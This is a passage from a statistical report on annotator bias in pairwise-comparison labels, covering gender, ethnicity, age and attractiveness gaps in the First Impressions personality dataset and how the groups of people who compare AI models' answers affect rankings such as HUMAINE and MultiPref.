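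Separate pools can also create a false gap between items that every annotator rates equally, as in the earlier example of morning and evening workers. This can happen even within a group, where bias normally cancels. Suppose A and B are young speakers, C is an older one, and all three are equally friendly. If the first pool compares A with C, the second compares B with C, and nobody compares A with B, A's fitted score will be 0.39 logits higher than B's.

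If annotators also compare A with B as often as they compare the other two pairs, the false gap shrinks to about 0.13. Random assignment would remove the gap, but both young speakers would still have a false lead of 0.28 over the older one.

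## What biases did the First Impressions comparisons contain?

Researchers can look for real annotator bias in the First Impressions dataset because ChaLearn, the organization behind the competition, has published the workers' original choices as well as the fitted scores.

### How the organizers collected the choices

Ponce-López and colleagues downloaded 13,951 YouTube videos, cut the suitable ones into 15-second clips and kept 10,000 of these. They favored question-and-answer videos, which usually show one person with a clear voice and a still background. The most common keywords also include "makeup", "beauty" and "fashion". The clips come from 3,060 videos on 2,764 channels, with up to six clips per video, so many speakers appear several times.

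The organizers considered giving speakers personality tests, but concluded that the results would be biased and variable and that they could not interview enough people, so they measured other people's impressions instead. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to act as human-resources specialists choosing candidates for job interviews at a fast-growing company. In this scenario, the candidates had already passed a competence check. For each pair of clips, a worker answered six questions with "left", "right" or "don't know".

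| Score | What the worker had to choose |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | The more friendly speaker (vs. reserved) |
| Agreeableness | The more authentic speaker (vs. self-interested) |
| Conscientiousness | The more organized speaker (vs. sloppy) |
| Emotional stability | The more comfortable speaker (vs. uneasy) |
| Openness | The more imaginative speaker (vs. practical) |
| Interview | The speaker to invite for an interview |

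The first five are the "Big Five" traits of personality psychology, with neuroticism replaced by its opposite, emotional stability. The adjectives narrow the traits' meanings. For example, a speaker who loses on openness seemed the more practical of the two, which is not much of a defect in a job candidate.

No two workers had judged the same pair, so Escalante and colleagues later had 12 people judge the same 100 pairs to check how far people agree. They measured agreement by average entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer. Agreement was better than chance on every trait, highest for "organized" (0.72) and lowest for "imaginative" (0.85). If people had answered only "left" or "right", these values would correspond to splits of about 80:20 and 72:28.

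The correlations between the five trait scores range from 0.55 to 0.80, and together the traits account for 91% of the variance in the interview score. Workers may therefore have answered all six questions partly from one overall impression, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. If so, anything that biased that impression would have affected every score.

### Who appears in the clips

*Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues, 2020) reports that 55% of the clips show women and 45% men, and that 86% show Caucasian, 11% African-American and 3% Asian speakers. These labels record how other people perceived the speakers rather than how the speakers describe themselves. The paper describes the labels as crowdsourced, but *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) attributes them to two curators of the dataset.

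Gender and ethnicity are also related in the sample. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues, 2019) reports that women appear in about 70% of the African-American and Asian clips but only 52% of the Caucasian ones. Comparing ethnic groups without accounting for gender therefore mixes any effect of ethnicity with any effect of gender.

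### Women against men

Jacques Junior and colleagues were the first to analyze the original choices, which cover about 345,000 pairs. Excluding "don't know" answers leaves between 307,513 choices (for openness) and 323,178 (for interview). Earlier papers give the total as 321,684 comparisons, which matches the number of usable answers on extraversion. About half of the pairs contain one woman and one man, as expected if the organizers ignored gender when pairing clips.

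| Score | Women's win share against men |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | 55.3% |
| Openness | 53.6% |
| Conscientiousness | 52.1% |
| Interview | 51.8% |
| Emotional stability | 51.4% |
| Agreeableness | 49.7% |

Women won more often on everything except agreeableness, where the result was almost even. Still, gender is a poor predictor of any single choice. Always picking the woman would be right 55.3% of the time on extraversion, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Escalante and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between gender and the fitted extraversion scores, so gender accounts for about 4% of their variance. The gaps between groups are larger in the fitted scores than in the choices, and the next section examines why.

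### Ethnicity, alone and together with gender

Caucasian speakers won more often than African-American speakers on all six questions. They won 53.6% of comparisons on openness, 53.0% on the interview question and at least 52.2% on the others. Asian and Caucasian speakers were nearly even, except on extraversion, where Asian speakers won 52.7%. Asian speakers also won more often than African-American speakers, with 54.4% on openness and 53.3% on the interview question.

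Splitting the pairs by gender shows a more uneven pattern. The table gives the African-American speakers' win shares against Caucasian speakers.

| African-American speaker | Caucasian speaker | Interview choices | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 8,792 | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Woman | Woman | 21,347 | 44.7% | 44.9% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
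| Man | Woman | 9,915 | 44.3% | 43.1% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
| Woman | Man | 19,333 | 48.6% | 50.9% | 46.6% | 47.5% |

On the interview question, Caucasian women won 54.4% of their comparisons with African-American women, while Caucasian men won 51.2% of theirs with African-American men. The overall figure of 53.0% does not show this difference. Pérez Principi and colleagues found a related pattern in the fitted openness scores, which averaged 0.60 for Caucasian women, 0.54 for Caucasian men, and 0.52 for both African-American women and African-American men. These scores come from the same choices, so they are not independent confirmation.

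Jacques Junior and colleagues conclude that ethnicity mattered more than gender in comparisons with African-American speakers. This holds for most of the table, but not for extraversion, where African-American women won slightly more than half of their comparisons with Caucasian men. Between Asian and Caucasian speakers, gender mattered more. On openness, Asian women won 54.6% of their comparisons with Caucasian men, while Asian men won 44.9% of their comparisons with Caucasian women.

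### How precise the gaps are

With about 160,000 mixed-gender pairs, the standard error of a win share would be only 0.13 percentage points if the choices were independent. But each speaker appears in more than 200 comparisons on average, so a few unusually friendly women can raise the women's share in thousands of pairs. Different clips of the same person also tend to get similar scores. Escalante and colleagues found that scores for clips from the same video had an average standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with about 0.15 across all clips.

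A rough calculation can allow for this by treating speakers, rather than choices, as the sample. Suppose each channel shows one person, every group has the same distribution of clips per person, and speakers' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 logit. The table shows the resulting standard errors next to the observed gaps.

| Comparison | Standard error of the win share | Largest distance from 50% | Distance on the interview question |
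|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 0.8 points | 5.3 (extraversion) | 1.8 |
| Caucasian against African-American | 1.3 points | 3.6 (openness) | 3.0 |
| Asian against Caucasian | 2.3 points | 2.7 (extraversion) | 0.9 |

Chance in who was sampled can hardly explain the women's lead on extraversion, and it is unlikely to explain the gaps between Caucasian and African-American speakers. It could easily account for the Asian results, which rest on only about 80 people. The contrast between African-American women and men on the interview question is also uncertain, because the two gaps differ by 3.2 points with a standard error of about 2.7. Some subsets are even smaller. For example, only about 200 pairs compare an Asian man with an African-American man.

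These standard errors matter for conclusions about speakers in general. A model trained on this dataset still learns from labels that contain the gaps, even if another sample of speakers would not show them.

### Attractiveness and age

Jacques Junior and colleagues used neural networks to estimate how attractive and how old each speaker looked. To keep ethnicity and gender from affecting the results, they analyzed only pairs of Caucasian speakers of the same gender.

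The speaker whose face the network rated more attractive won more often, and the advantage grew with the difference in attractiveness. The effect was stronger on some traits than others, and stronger between women than between men. Older men tended to win against younger men, except on openness and extraversion, while younger women usually won against older women on every question. The attractiveness and age results are less certain for large differences, because few pairs have them.

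The age network had an average error of about 7 years on its own test photographs. If its errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, it would put two speakers who look five years apart in the wrong order about a third of the time. Such random errors usually make a pattern look weaker than it is.

Systematic errors are a bigger problem, especially for attractiveness. The network learned from photographs of neutral faces rated by 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27, and Pérez Principi and colleagues note that young adults tend to rate young faces as more attractive. The preferences for attractive women and for young women may therefore be partly the same effect. If the network also rates smiling or well-lit faces higher, some of the apparent preference for beauty could be a preference for smiles or good lighting.

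The age pattern also appeared without the network, when Escalante and colleagues assigned speakers to age groups by eye. The share of women with an above-average interview score peaked at ages 19 to 24 and then fell, while for men it rose steadily with age.

### Is a gap in perceived personality a bias?

The scores describe impressions, so if workers see women as friendlier than men, a gap between the two groups' scores is accurate in that sense. The gap becomes a problem when someone treats the scores as evidence of how friendly the speakers really are, or uses them to decide whom to interview. Nobody has true values to check the scores against, and, as the previous section showed, the comparisons alone can't separate a real difference from a bias that annotators share.

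Jacques Junior and colleagues interpret the gaps as signs of biased perception. Pérez Principi and colleagues say the gender gap may reflect either annotator bias or a difference between the women and men in the videos. The choice of videos makes the second explanation plausible. If more women than men made beauty and fashion videos, and such videos look imaginative, women would win more openness comparisons even if gender did not influence the workers. Comparing women and men in the same kind of video would help test this.

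*Normalise for Fairness* (2022) regards personality questionnaires as less subject to bias than crowd labels, but Ponce-López and colleagues had rejected questionnaires partly because they considered them biased. In *AVI-Personality* (2026), a dataset of recorded job interviews, the links between demographic variables and scores depended on whether the scores came from self-reports or observers' ratings. Even if the First Impressions speakers had completed questionnaires, a mismatch with the crowd labels would not show which measure was wrong.

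Whether a difference in win shares reflects bias also depends on how group membership affects the choice. A worker who prefers a Caucasian speaker to an African-American speaker who behaves identically is biased under almost any definition. The win shares combine this bias with reactions to relevant behavior, such as smiling. They also include intermediate cases, such as a speaker who seems more organized because their room looks tidy and expensive.

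The age results resemble familiar stereotypes in which age gives men authority but counts against women, so annotator bias is a reasonable suspicion. Older men and women on YouTube may also differ in other ways, though. A preference for attractive faces is perhaps the clearest candidate for bias, because beauty is not part of being organized or authentic. But careful grooming could make a speaker look both more attractive and more organized.

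Jacques Junior and colleagues did not relate the choices to the workers' own gender, age or ethnicity. They suggest that doing so could explain how some of the biases arise, but warn that it would raise privacy and ethical issues.

### What models learn from the labels

A model trained on these scores learns the gaps, whatever their cause. Escalante and colleagues turned the interview scores into yes-or-no labels by splitting them at the average. Under this rule, 56% of women and 50% of men would get an interview invitation, as would 54% of Caucasian speakers and 44% of African-American speakers.

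They also examined the predictions of the system that won the 2017 round of the competition, in which contestants predicted the interview score. The system reproduced the rise in invitations with age for men and the peak and decline for women, but it put the women's peak at ages 25 to 32 instead of 19 to 24. Its average error was 0.079, compared with 0.118 for giving every speaker the same average score. Some of this accuracy may come from training on the same speakers, because 84% of the test clips share a source video with at least one training clip.

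Models can also increase the correlations between traits. Ponce-López and colleagues compared the workers' scores with the median predictions of the teams in the first round. The correlation between every pair of traits was higher in the predictions, rising from 0.72 to 0.91 for agreeableness and emotional stability. A system that mainly learned to recognize a good overall impression would produce this result.

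Pérez Principi and colleagues used likely sources of bias to improve their predictions. Their model received the video along with estimates of the speaker's age, gender, ethnicity, attractiveness and facial expressions. Of these estimates, facial expressions helped most, followed by attractiveness and age. Gender helped only a little, and ethnicity slightly reduced average accuracy. The model could already pick up gender and ethnicity from the video, so these results don't mean the labels are unrelated to them.

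In *Highly Accurate, But Still Discriminatory*, Köchling, Riazy and colleagues (2021) trained models on the 10,000 clips and found that, despite their high accuracy, the models replicated the inequalities in the data. The unbalanced sample also led the models to overestimate or underestimate the chances of under-represented groups unpredictably.

### Attempts to make the models fairer

One way to reduce the gaps is to change how models are trained. Jacques Junior and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Yan, Huang and Soleymani tried balancing the data and using adversarial learning, which can penalize a model for retaining information about a speaker's group. Yan and colleagues found that image, sound and text carried different patterns of bias, and that combining them introduced more bias.

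*Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates what is typical of each combination of race, gender and age, and tries to adjust its predictions accordingly. The paper compares it with nine other models on demographic parity, which measures how far apart the average predictions for different groups are, with 0 meaning no gap.

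| Attribute | Range for the nine other models | Zhu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.062–0.129 | 0.058 |
| Race | 0.183–0.308 | 0.175 |
| Age | 0.394–0.728 | 0.352 |

The new model has the smallest gap on each attribute, but it improves only modestly on the best previous model, and large differences between age groups remain. Its predictions also match the workers' scores slightly better than those of the other models.

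Demographic parity makes sense as a target if all groups really have the same average personality, which is the "we're all equal" assumption. Zhu and colleagues also measured equal opportunity, which compares predictions only for speakers whose label is above a threshold. The workers' judgments determine who is above it. If they wrongly put many friendly African-American speakers below the threshold, the measure leaves those speakers out, and a model that repeats the mistake doesn't score any worse on it.

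### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the dataset for training and testing. *Multi-modal expressive personality recognition in data non-ideal audiovisual* (2025) trained a personality model on it, and *Discrete Facial Encoding* (2025) used it to test a method for describing facial expressions. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a free toolkit for analyzing human behavior, uses it for its personality function. The toolkit's documentation says that the labels describe observers' first impressions, not the speakers' self-reports.

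*Perception or Prejudice?* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,104 of the clips to test whether 27 video-capable AI models judge personality from behavior. The models rated each trait on five levels and answered questions about visible cues, such as when an expression changed. On average, in 51% of the cases where a model got most of the ratings right, it got most of the cue questions wrong. This share, which the paper calls the "prejudice rate", was about 15% for the three best models.

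This test counts a rating as right if it matches the workers' score. If the workers underrated a speaker because of her ethnicity, a model that rated her fairly would be marked wrong, while one that shared their bias would be marked right. The reference explanations have the same weakness. To write them, Kang and colleagues gave a language model a trait level taken from the workers' score and had it support that level with behaviors that people had checked. Even a biased score would therefore come with an explanation based on real behavior.

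## Does fitting the model enlarge the bias?

Jacques Junior and colleagues concluded that women's small lead in the First Impressions choices grew when the organizers turned the choices into continuous scores. They measured the lead in two ways, using the pairs with one woman and one man. The win share is the percentage of these pairs in which the annotator chose the woman. The order share is the percentage in which the woman's clip has the higher fitted score. On openness, the win share was 53.6% and the order share was 59.6%.

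In about 2% of the pairs, the two clips have the same published score. Jacques Junior and colleagues counted these ties for neither side but kept them in the total, so the women's 59.6% and the men's 38.4% add up to 98%. Leaving the ties out raises the women's order share to 60.8%.

| Score | Women's win share | Order share as published | Order share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 55.3% | 61.6% | 62.7% |
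| Openness | 53.6% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 52.1% | 54.5% | 55.4% |
| Interview | 51.8% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| Emotional stability | 51.4% | 52.7% | 53.7% |
| Agreeableness | 49.7% | 48.4% | 49.5% |

Without ties, the order share is farther from 50% than the win share on all six scores. Most comparisons between ethnic groups show the same pattern, and larger leads usually grew by more. Jacques Junior and colleagues therefore warn that the conversion may magnify biases and should be carefully revised.

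### What the two shares measure

Suppose every woman in a collection scores 0.1 logits higher than every man, and these scores are exactly right. Women then win only 52.5% of the mixed comparisons, because a single choice at such a small gap is close to a coin toss. But the order share is 100%, because the woman has the higher score in every mixed pair. The two percentages differ because the order share doesn't depend on the size of the gap, which is still 0.1 logits.

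A fairer check on the fit is to compare the women's win share with the win probabilities that the fitted scores imply. At the maximum of the likelihood, each clip's observed wins equal its expected wins. Adding this up over all the clips that show women gives their total observed wins on one side and their total expected wins on the other. A comparison between two women adds exactly one win to each side, whoever wins it, so these comparisons cancel. What remains is

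women's observed wins against men = Σ P(i beats j)

where the sum covers every comparison between a woman i and a man j. If women won 53.6% of these comparisons, the fitted probabilities must also average 53.6%. This holds even if annotators don't follow the BTL model. It requires a plain maximum-likelihood fit with finite scores, but a prior that pulls scores towards zero would only move the average closer to 50%. By this measure, fitting the model does not enlarge the women's lead at all.

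### How far apart the shares should be

Neither that argument nor the calculations that follow come from Jacques Junior and colleagues, who did not work out what difference to expect between the two shares. Suppose the gaps between the woman's score and the man's follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

order share = Φ(m / s)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The win share is the average of 1/(1 + e^−D) over all the gaps D.

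We can also describe a BTL choice as adding a random error to the gap and choosing the woman if the result is above zero. The error follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.81 logits. The order share leaves this error out, so it must be farther from 50%.

If the gaps have a mean of 0.155 logits and a standard deviation of 0.565, the win share is 53.6% and the order share is 60.8%, as observed on openness. The mean is 27% of the standard deviation, but only 8% when the standard deviation also includes the random error.

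The same win share can go with very different order shares, depending on how much the speakers differ from one another.

| Standard deviation of the gaps | Mean gap | Win share | Order share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 53.6% | 72% |
| 0.565 | 0.155 | 53.6% | 61% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 53.6% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 53.6% | 55% |

When speakers are very similar, even a slight lead for one group decides the order of many pairs. So if one dataset has a larger order share than another, its annotators weren't necessarily more biased.

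Matching the openness figures proves little by itself, because the calculation adjusts two numbers to match only two percentages. A better test keeps the standard deviation at 0.565 and predicts order shares for other groups on the same trait. The table gives these predictions for comparisons between Caucasian and African-American speakers, with ties excluded from the order shares.

| Caucasian speaker | African-American speaker | Pairs | Caucasian win share | Predicted order share | Observed order share |
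|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | 56,496 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 60.4% |
| Woman | Woman | 20,339 | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.5% |
| Woman | Man | 9,411 | 55.7% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| Man | Woman | 18,382 | 51.4% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| Man | Man | 8,364 | 52.3% | 56.9% | 55.5% |

The largest error is 1.4 percentage points. The calculation also explains why larger leads grew by more, because near 50%, the order share on openness is about three times as far from 50% as the win share is. For women against men on the other scores, the ratio is about 2.5, apart from agreeableness, where the result is nearly even. This lower ratio would mean that speakers differ somewhat more on those scores.

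The test accuracy above 0.65 that Escalante and colleagues reported doesn't fit this calculation so well. With a standard deviation of 0.565, even someone who knew every gap exactly could predict only about 61% of the openness choices. If the reported accuracy is a share of held-out choices, the gaps probably vary more than the calculation assumes, but a normal distribution with that much variation would predict a smaller order share than the observed one. The gaps may instead follow a distribution with many nearly even pairs and some very lopsided ones. Refitting the model to the public choices would help settle this by giving the gaps in logits, which the published scores between 0 and 1 don't show. The argument that the fitted probabilities average 53.6% doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

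### Estimation noise and small subsets

Fitted scores contain random error, which makes them more spread out than the true scores. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma simulated this for sets of 20 to 100 items in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*. With few comparisons per item, the variance of the fitted scores was too large on average in most of their conditions. They recommend 41 comparisons per item, but warn that this figure partly depends on the number of items and how much they differ. Each First Impressions clip has more than 60 comparisons.

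This extra spread affects the order share and the mean gap in opposite directions. With about 61 usable openness choices per clip, the random error in the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.37 logits. If the standard deviation of the fitted gaps is 0.565, that of the true gaps is about 0.43. The order share for the true scores would then be about 64%, so noise makes the women's lead look smaller when measured by order share.

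The mean gap, however, becomes slightly too large. The fitted probabilities have to average 53.6%, and if the gaps are more spread out, it takes a larger mean gap to produce that average. Here the mean rises from about 0.150 to 0.155 logits, or 3%. Like other statistical bias in the fit, this increase shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and here it is tiny compared with the difference between the two shares.

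Jacques Junior and colleagues also report that the magnification was stronger in smaller subsets. For example, Asian speakers won 53.3% of their 2,341 interview comparisons with African-American speakers, but their order share without ties was 62.1%. If the spread is the one implied by the interview results for women and men, an order share of 62.1% would correspond to a win share of about 54.9%. The observed win share is 1.6 points lower, and its standard error is about 1 point even if all choices are independent. Chance could therefore explain the stronger effect in this subset.

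In another small subset, Asian men won 56.5% of their 428 openness comparisons with African-American women, but their published order share is only 48.6%, or 49.9% without ties. The fit doesn't have to reproduce the results of such a small group of pairs, because it scores each clip on its results against all opponents, most of whom are Caucasian. Those results put the two groups about level.

If the two groups are level, a win share of 56.5% is 2.7 standard errors from the expected 50%. By chance, about one win share in 140 would be at least that far from 50%. Jacques Junior and colleagues report 72 win shares for subsets defined by both gender and ethnicity, so one such result is unsurprising. It is also possible that annotators judged this pairing differently from others, which a single score per clip cannot represent.

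### When the larger gaps matter

Even if the fit doesn't strengthen the annotators' preference, some uses of the scores give that preference more influence than it had in the choices. A system that always picks the higher-scoring of two speakers would pick the woman in 60.8% of the mixed-gender pairs compared on openness, while the annotators picked her in 53.6%. The men did better with the annotators because single choices are partly random.

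Cutoffs have a similar effect, which is larger when the cutoff is stricter. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, their openness scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and the groups differ by the gap calculated above.

| Who is selected | Women among those selected |
|---|---|
| The winner of one comparison between a woman and a man | 53.6% |
| The upper half of the scores | 58% |
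| The top 10% | 67% |
| The top 1% | 74% |

A small difference between the groups' average scores has a large effect on their proportions among the top scorers, because few members of either group score that high. A prize or shortlist based on the highest scores could therefore look much more biased than the original choices.

When Escalante and colleagues used the average interview score as the cutoff for an invitation, the invitation rate was 6 percentage points higher for women than for men, which matches the difference predicted from the interview order share of 54.5%. For Caucasian and African-American speakers, the predicted difference is 11 points and the actual difference is 10.

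These consequences depend on how people use the scores, so changing the fitting method would do little to prevent them. A researcher who only wants to describe the annotators' preference can report the win share, the average fitted probability or the mean gap in logits. The proportion of each group above a cutoff is more informative for someone who plans to apply one.

### Comparisons against majority voting

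Narimanzadeh and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulations, pairwise comparisons with Elo scoring led to less bias than majority voting on yes-or-no labels. They found that majority voting tends to inflate bias.

They simulated 512 items whose true ratings had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 100 annotators with different thresholds for a positive label. Half of the items, on average, had a feature that should not affect the judgment, such as the race of the person in a profile photo. Each annotator's weight for this feature was drawn from a skewed distribution between −1 and 1. The average weight was −0.78, and fewer than 1 in 7,000 draws would be positive, so nearly every annotator marked these items down.

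For majority voting, three annotators labeled each item and the majority decided. For the comparison method, annotators compared random pairs, and an item received a positive label if its final Elo rating was above 0. The researchers varied the number of comparisons up to about 12 times the number of votes. They measured bias as the average difference between the assigned and the true labels, counting only the items with the unwanted feature. The comparison method still reflected the annotators' bias, but generally much less than majority voting did.

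Majority votes enlarge a bias in yes-or-no labels just as they do in comparisons. If bias lowers the share of annotators who would label an item positive from 50% to 40%, a majority of three random annotators will label it positive only 35% of the time.

Another part of the difference comes from where each method puts its cutoff. In majority voting, annotators apply their own thresholds, so marking some items down doesn't help the others. Elo ratings average zero across the pool. If annotators mark half of the items down, those items lose rating points to the other half, and the cutoff of 0 lies midway between the two groups. A simplified version of the simulation shows the effect. It has no random error, every annotator has a threshold of 0 and a weight of −0.78, and half of the items in each group deserve a positive label.

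| Method | Positive labels, items with the feature | Positive labels, items without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22% | 50% | 28 points |
| Comparisons, feature in half of the items | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| Comparisons, feature in 10% of the items | 24% | 53% | 29 points |

When half of the items have the feature, the comparison method reduces the error for the marked-down items from 28 points to 15. But it also scores the other items 15 points too high, so the difference between the groups is slightly larger than with majority voting. Narimanzadeh and colleagues' measure leaves out this second error because it covers only the items with the feature. When the feature is rare, as African-American speakers are in the First Impressions clips, most of the comparison method's advantage disappears even by their measure.

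The two studies also use different baselines. Jacques Junior and colleagues compared fitted scores with single choices, which contain a lot of randomness. Narimanzadeh and colleagues compared two kinds of labels that each combine several judgments, which removes some of that randomness. Fitted scores can therefore show a larger lead than single choices and still be less biased than majority labels. Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested the bias only in simulations, and they recommend dealing with the remaining bias at other stages of labeling.

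## Do different groups of annotators produce different scores?

The First Impressions studies compared groups of speakers, not groups of annotators, so they can't show whether other annotators would have produced different scores. The best recent evidence comes from studies in which people compared the answers of AI models. The items here are the models themselves, and each gets one score based on many answers.

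### Age, ethnicity and politics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 AI models based on the choices of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers recruited these people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters.

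The 22 annotator groups were similar in size: six were defined by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation, with separate groups for each country. One person could belong to several groups. Each annotator picked a topic and chatted with two anonymous AI models, sending every message to both. After at least three rounds, the annotator chose the better model or declared a tie, once overall and once for each of four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

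Rankings varied more by annotators' age than by their politics or ethnicity. On average, an AI model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. It came fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons of that age. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, did better with older annotators.

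Random error probably doesn't explain why age stands out. Age splits the sample into fewer groups than ethnicity or politics does, so each group is larger and its ranks should be steadier. But a shift of 2.8 places may be a small difference in score. If the 28 AI models were evenly spread over 1.5 logits, 2.8 places would be 0.16 logits, enough to raise a model's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 54%.

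It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from taste, because annotators chose their own topics and younger and older people may have asked for different things. If an AI model is better at planning trips than at explaining medical results, its rank could differ between age groups that ask about these topics at different rates, even if everyone would agree about any given answer. Having all age groups judge the same conversations would separate the effect of taste from the effect of topic.

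### A score that depends on the annotator

To estimate these differences, Petrova and colleagues gave each AI model an overall score θ and a set of adjustments, one for each age group, ethnic group and political group. For an annotator who compares AI models i and j, the advantage of i is

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

where uᵢ is the sum of i's adjustments for the annotator's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together on about the same scale as one. The probabilities of a win for i, a tie and a win for j are in the ratio

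e^η : ν : e^−η

where ν sets how common ties are. This is Davidson's model for ties with a different unit, since an η of 1 corresponds to 2 logits.

Suppose two AI models have the same overall score, but a young annotator's adjustments add up to 0.35 more for the first. Suppose also that equally good AI models tie 10% of the time, which makes η 0.2. This annotator then prefers the first model 54% of the time and the second 36% of the time, and calls the rest ties.

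The fit also estimates how widely the adjustments vary for each of the three characteristics, and pulls a group's adjustments towards zero if the group has little data. This technique, called partial pooling, prevents a few odd choices from producing an extreme score. It may also hide some real disagreement in the smaller ethnic and political groups.

Annotators declared a tie in 10% of overall judgments but in 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety. An ordinary chat about cooking or sport rarely tests an AI model's ethics, so the study provides little evidence about whether groups disagree on that.

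Adding the adjustments together assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Democrat as on a Republican. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption only for the frequency of ties. In the United States, the additive prediction was never off by more than 2 percentage points. In Britain, the largest error was 8.5 points, but some combinations of traits were rare there. For instance, only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK.

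### Reweighting to a population

Annotator groups of equal size are easier to compare, but the sample then no longer matches the population. Post-stratification corrects this by estimating a result for each group and averaging the results, weighted by each group's share of the population. These shares usually come from a census.

In the following example, a study collects 500 comparisons of AI models A and B from each of two age groups, in a population where 70% of people are under 55.

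| | A's lead over B (logits) | A's win share | Share of sample | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | +0.4 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 55 and over | −0.6 | 35% | 50% | 30% |

In the sample, A's average lead is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, so B ranks first. Weighting the same choices by the population's shares gives A a lead of 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.1, so A ranks first.

HUMAINE's calculation gives the same result in a different form. The overall score is the unweighted average over the groups, which puts A 0.1 behind. The adjustments to A's lead are +0.5 for younger and −0.5 for older annotators, and their weighted average is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.2. Adding this to −0.1 gives A a lead of 0.1.

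Reweighting gives imprecise estimates if an important group is nearly absent. With 500 comparisons per group, the standard error of the population lead is 0.07 logits. If only 30 of the 1,000 comparisons came from older annotators, each of those 30 would have to be counted ten times, and the standard error would rise to 0.12. Recruiting groups of equal size avoids this problem.

The method also assumes that the annotators in each group resemble the rest of that group. People over 55 who do paid studies on Prolific may be more comfortable with computers than most people their age, and census weights for age cannot correct that. Petrova and colleagues did not weight by gender, education or income.

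### Crowd workers and experts

Annotators can also be divided by expertise. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowd workers with screened experts using MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. The two groups favored opposite answers in 29.8% of the pairs, but both groups' judgments produced the same ranking of the six models.

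Much of the 29.8% comes from the way Jha combined the judgments. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. When one annotator in a pool chose answer A and the other chose answer B, Jha counted the pool as preferring A. When one chose an answer and the other chose a tie, Jha counted the pool as preferring that answer. Three other rules gave reversal rates between 2.5% and 16.8%. One of these rules also moved four of the six AI models in the ranking. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the dataset, in which annotators chose answer B much more often than A.

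No such rule is needed for the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowd workers and the experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. Jha treats this rate as a minimum because pairs on which each pool is unanimous tend to be easier.

But two identical pools would also produce some reversals. Suppose every annotator, expert or not, has an 80% chance of choosing answer A. Both members of a pool then choose A 64% of the time and B 4% of the time. When each pool is unanimous, the two pools will choose opposite winners 11% of the time. The 9.2% reversal rate is therefore weak evidence that experts and crowd workers want different things. A better test would check whether an expert and a crowd worker disagree more often than two experts do.

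The choice of annotator pool still matters when researchers check an automatic judge against people. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the pairs, and all three agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who reports 54% agreement with humans might have reported 47% with a different pool of annotators.

### Why the ranking can stay the same

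Two groups of annotators can disagree on many comparisons and still produce similar scores, because reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose experts prefer A's answers to B's in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and crowd workers reverse 300 of the results. If 160 reversals change the winner from A to B and 140 change it from B to A, A now wins 580. The groups disagree on 30% of the comparisons, but A's win share differs by only 2 percentage points.

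In MultiPref, replacing experts with crowd workers changed the six AI models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two models next to each other in the ranking swap places only if their changes differ by more than the gap between their win rates. Jha put the standard deviation of this difference at 2.6 points, so models 4 points apart are fairly unlikely to swap, but models 1 point apart could easily do so.

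When more AI models fall within the same range of win rates, the gaps between them are smaller and more adjacent models could swap ranks. The table follows Jha's calculation, which spaces the models evenly over the range of win rates in MultiPref.

| AI models in the ranking | Gap between neighbors | Chance that a given pair of neighbors swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
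| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

The real six were unevenly spaced, and two of them were only 0.8 points apart, with a 38% chance of swapping. With the actual gaps, the same calculation gives a chance above 60% of at least one swap, so the identical rankings were partly luck. Jha also got 28% by resampling the real comparisons, but resampling starts from the changes that these two pools happened to produce, while the calculation allows for new changes.

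These figures show that the exact order in a long ranking depends on who the annotators were. A swap between neighbors is a small change, though, and doesn't imply that a weak AI model would overtake a strong one.

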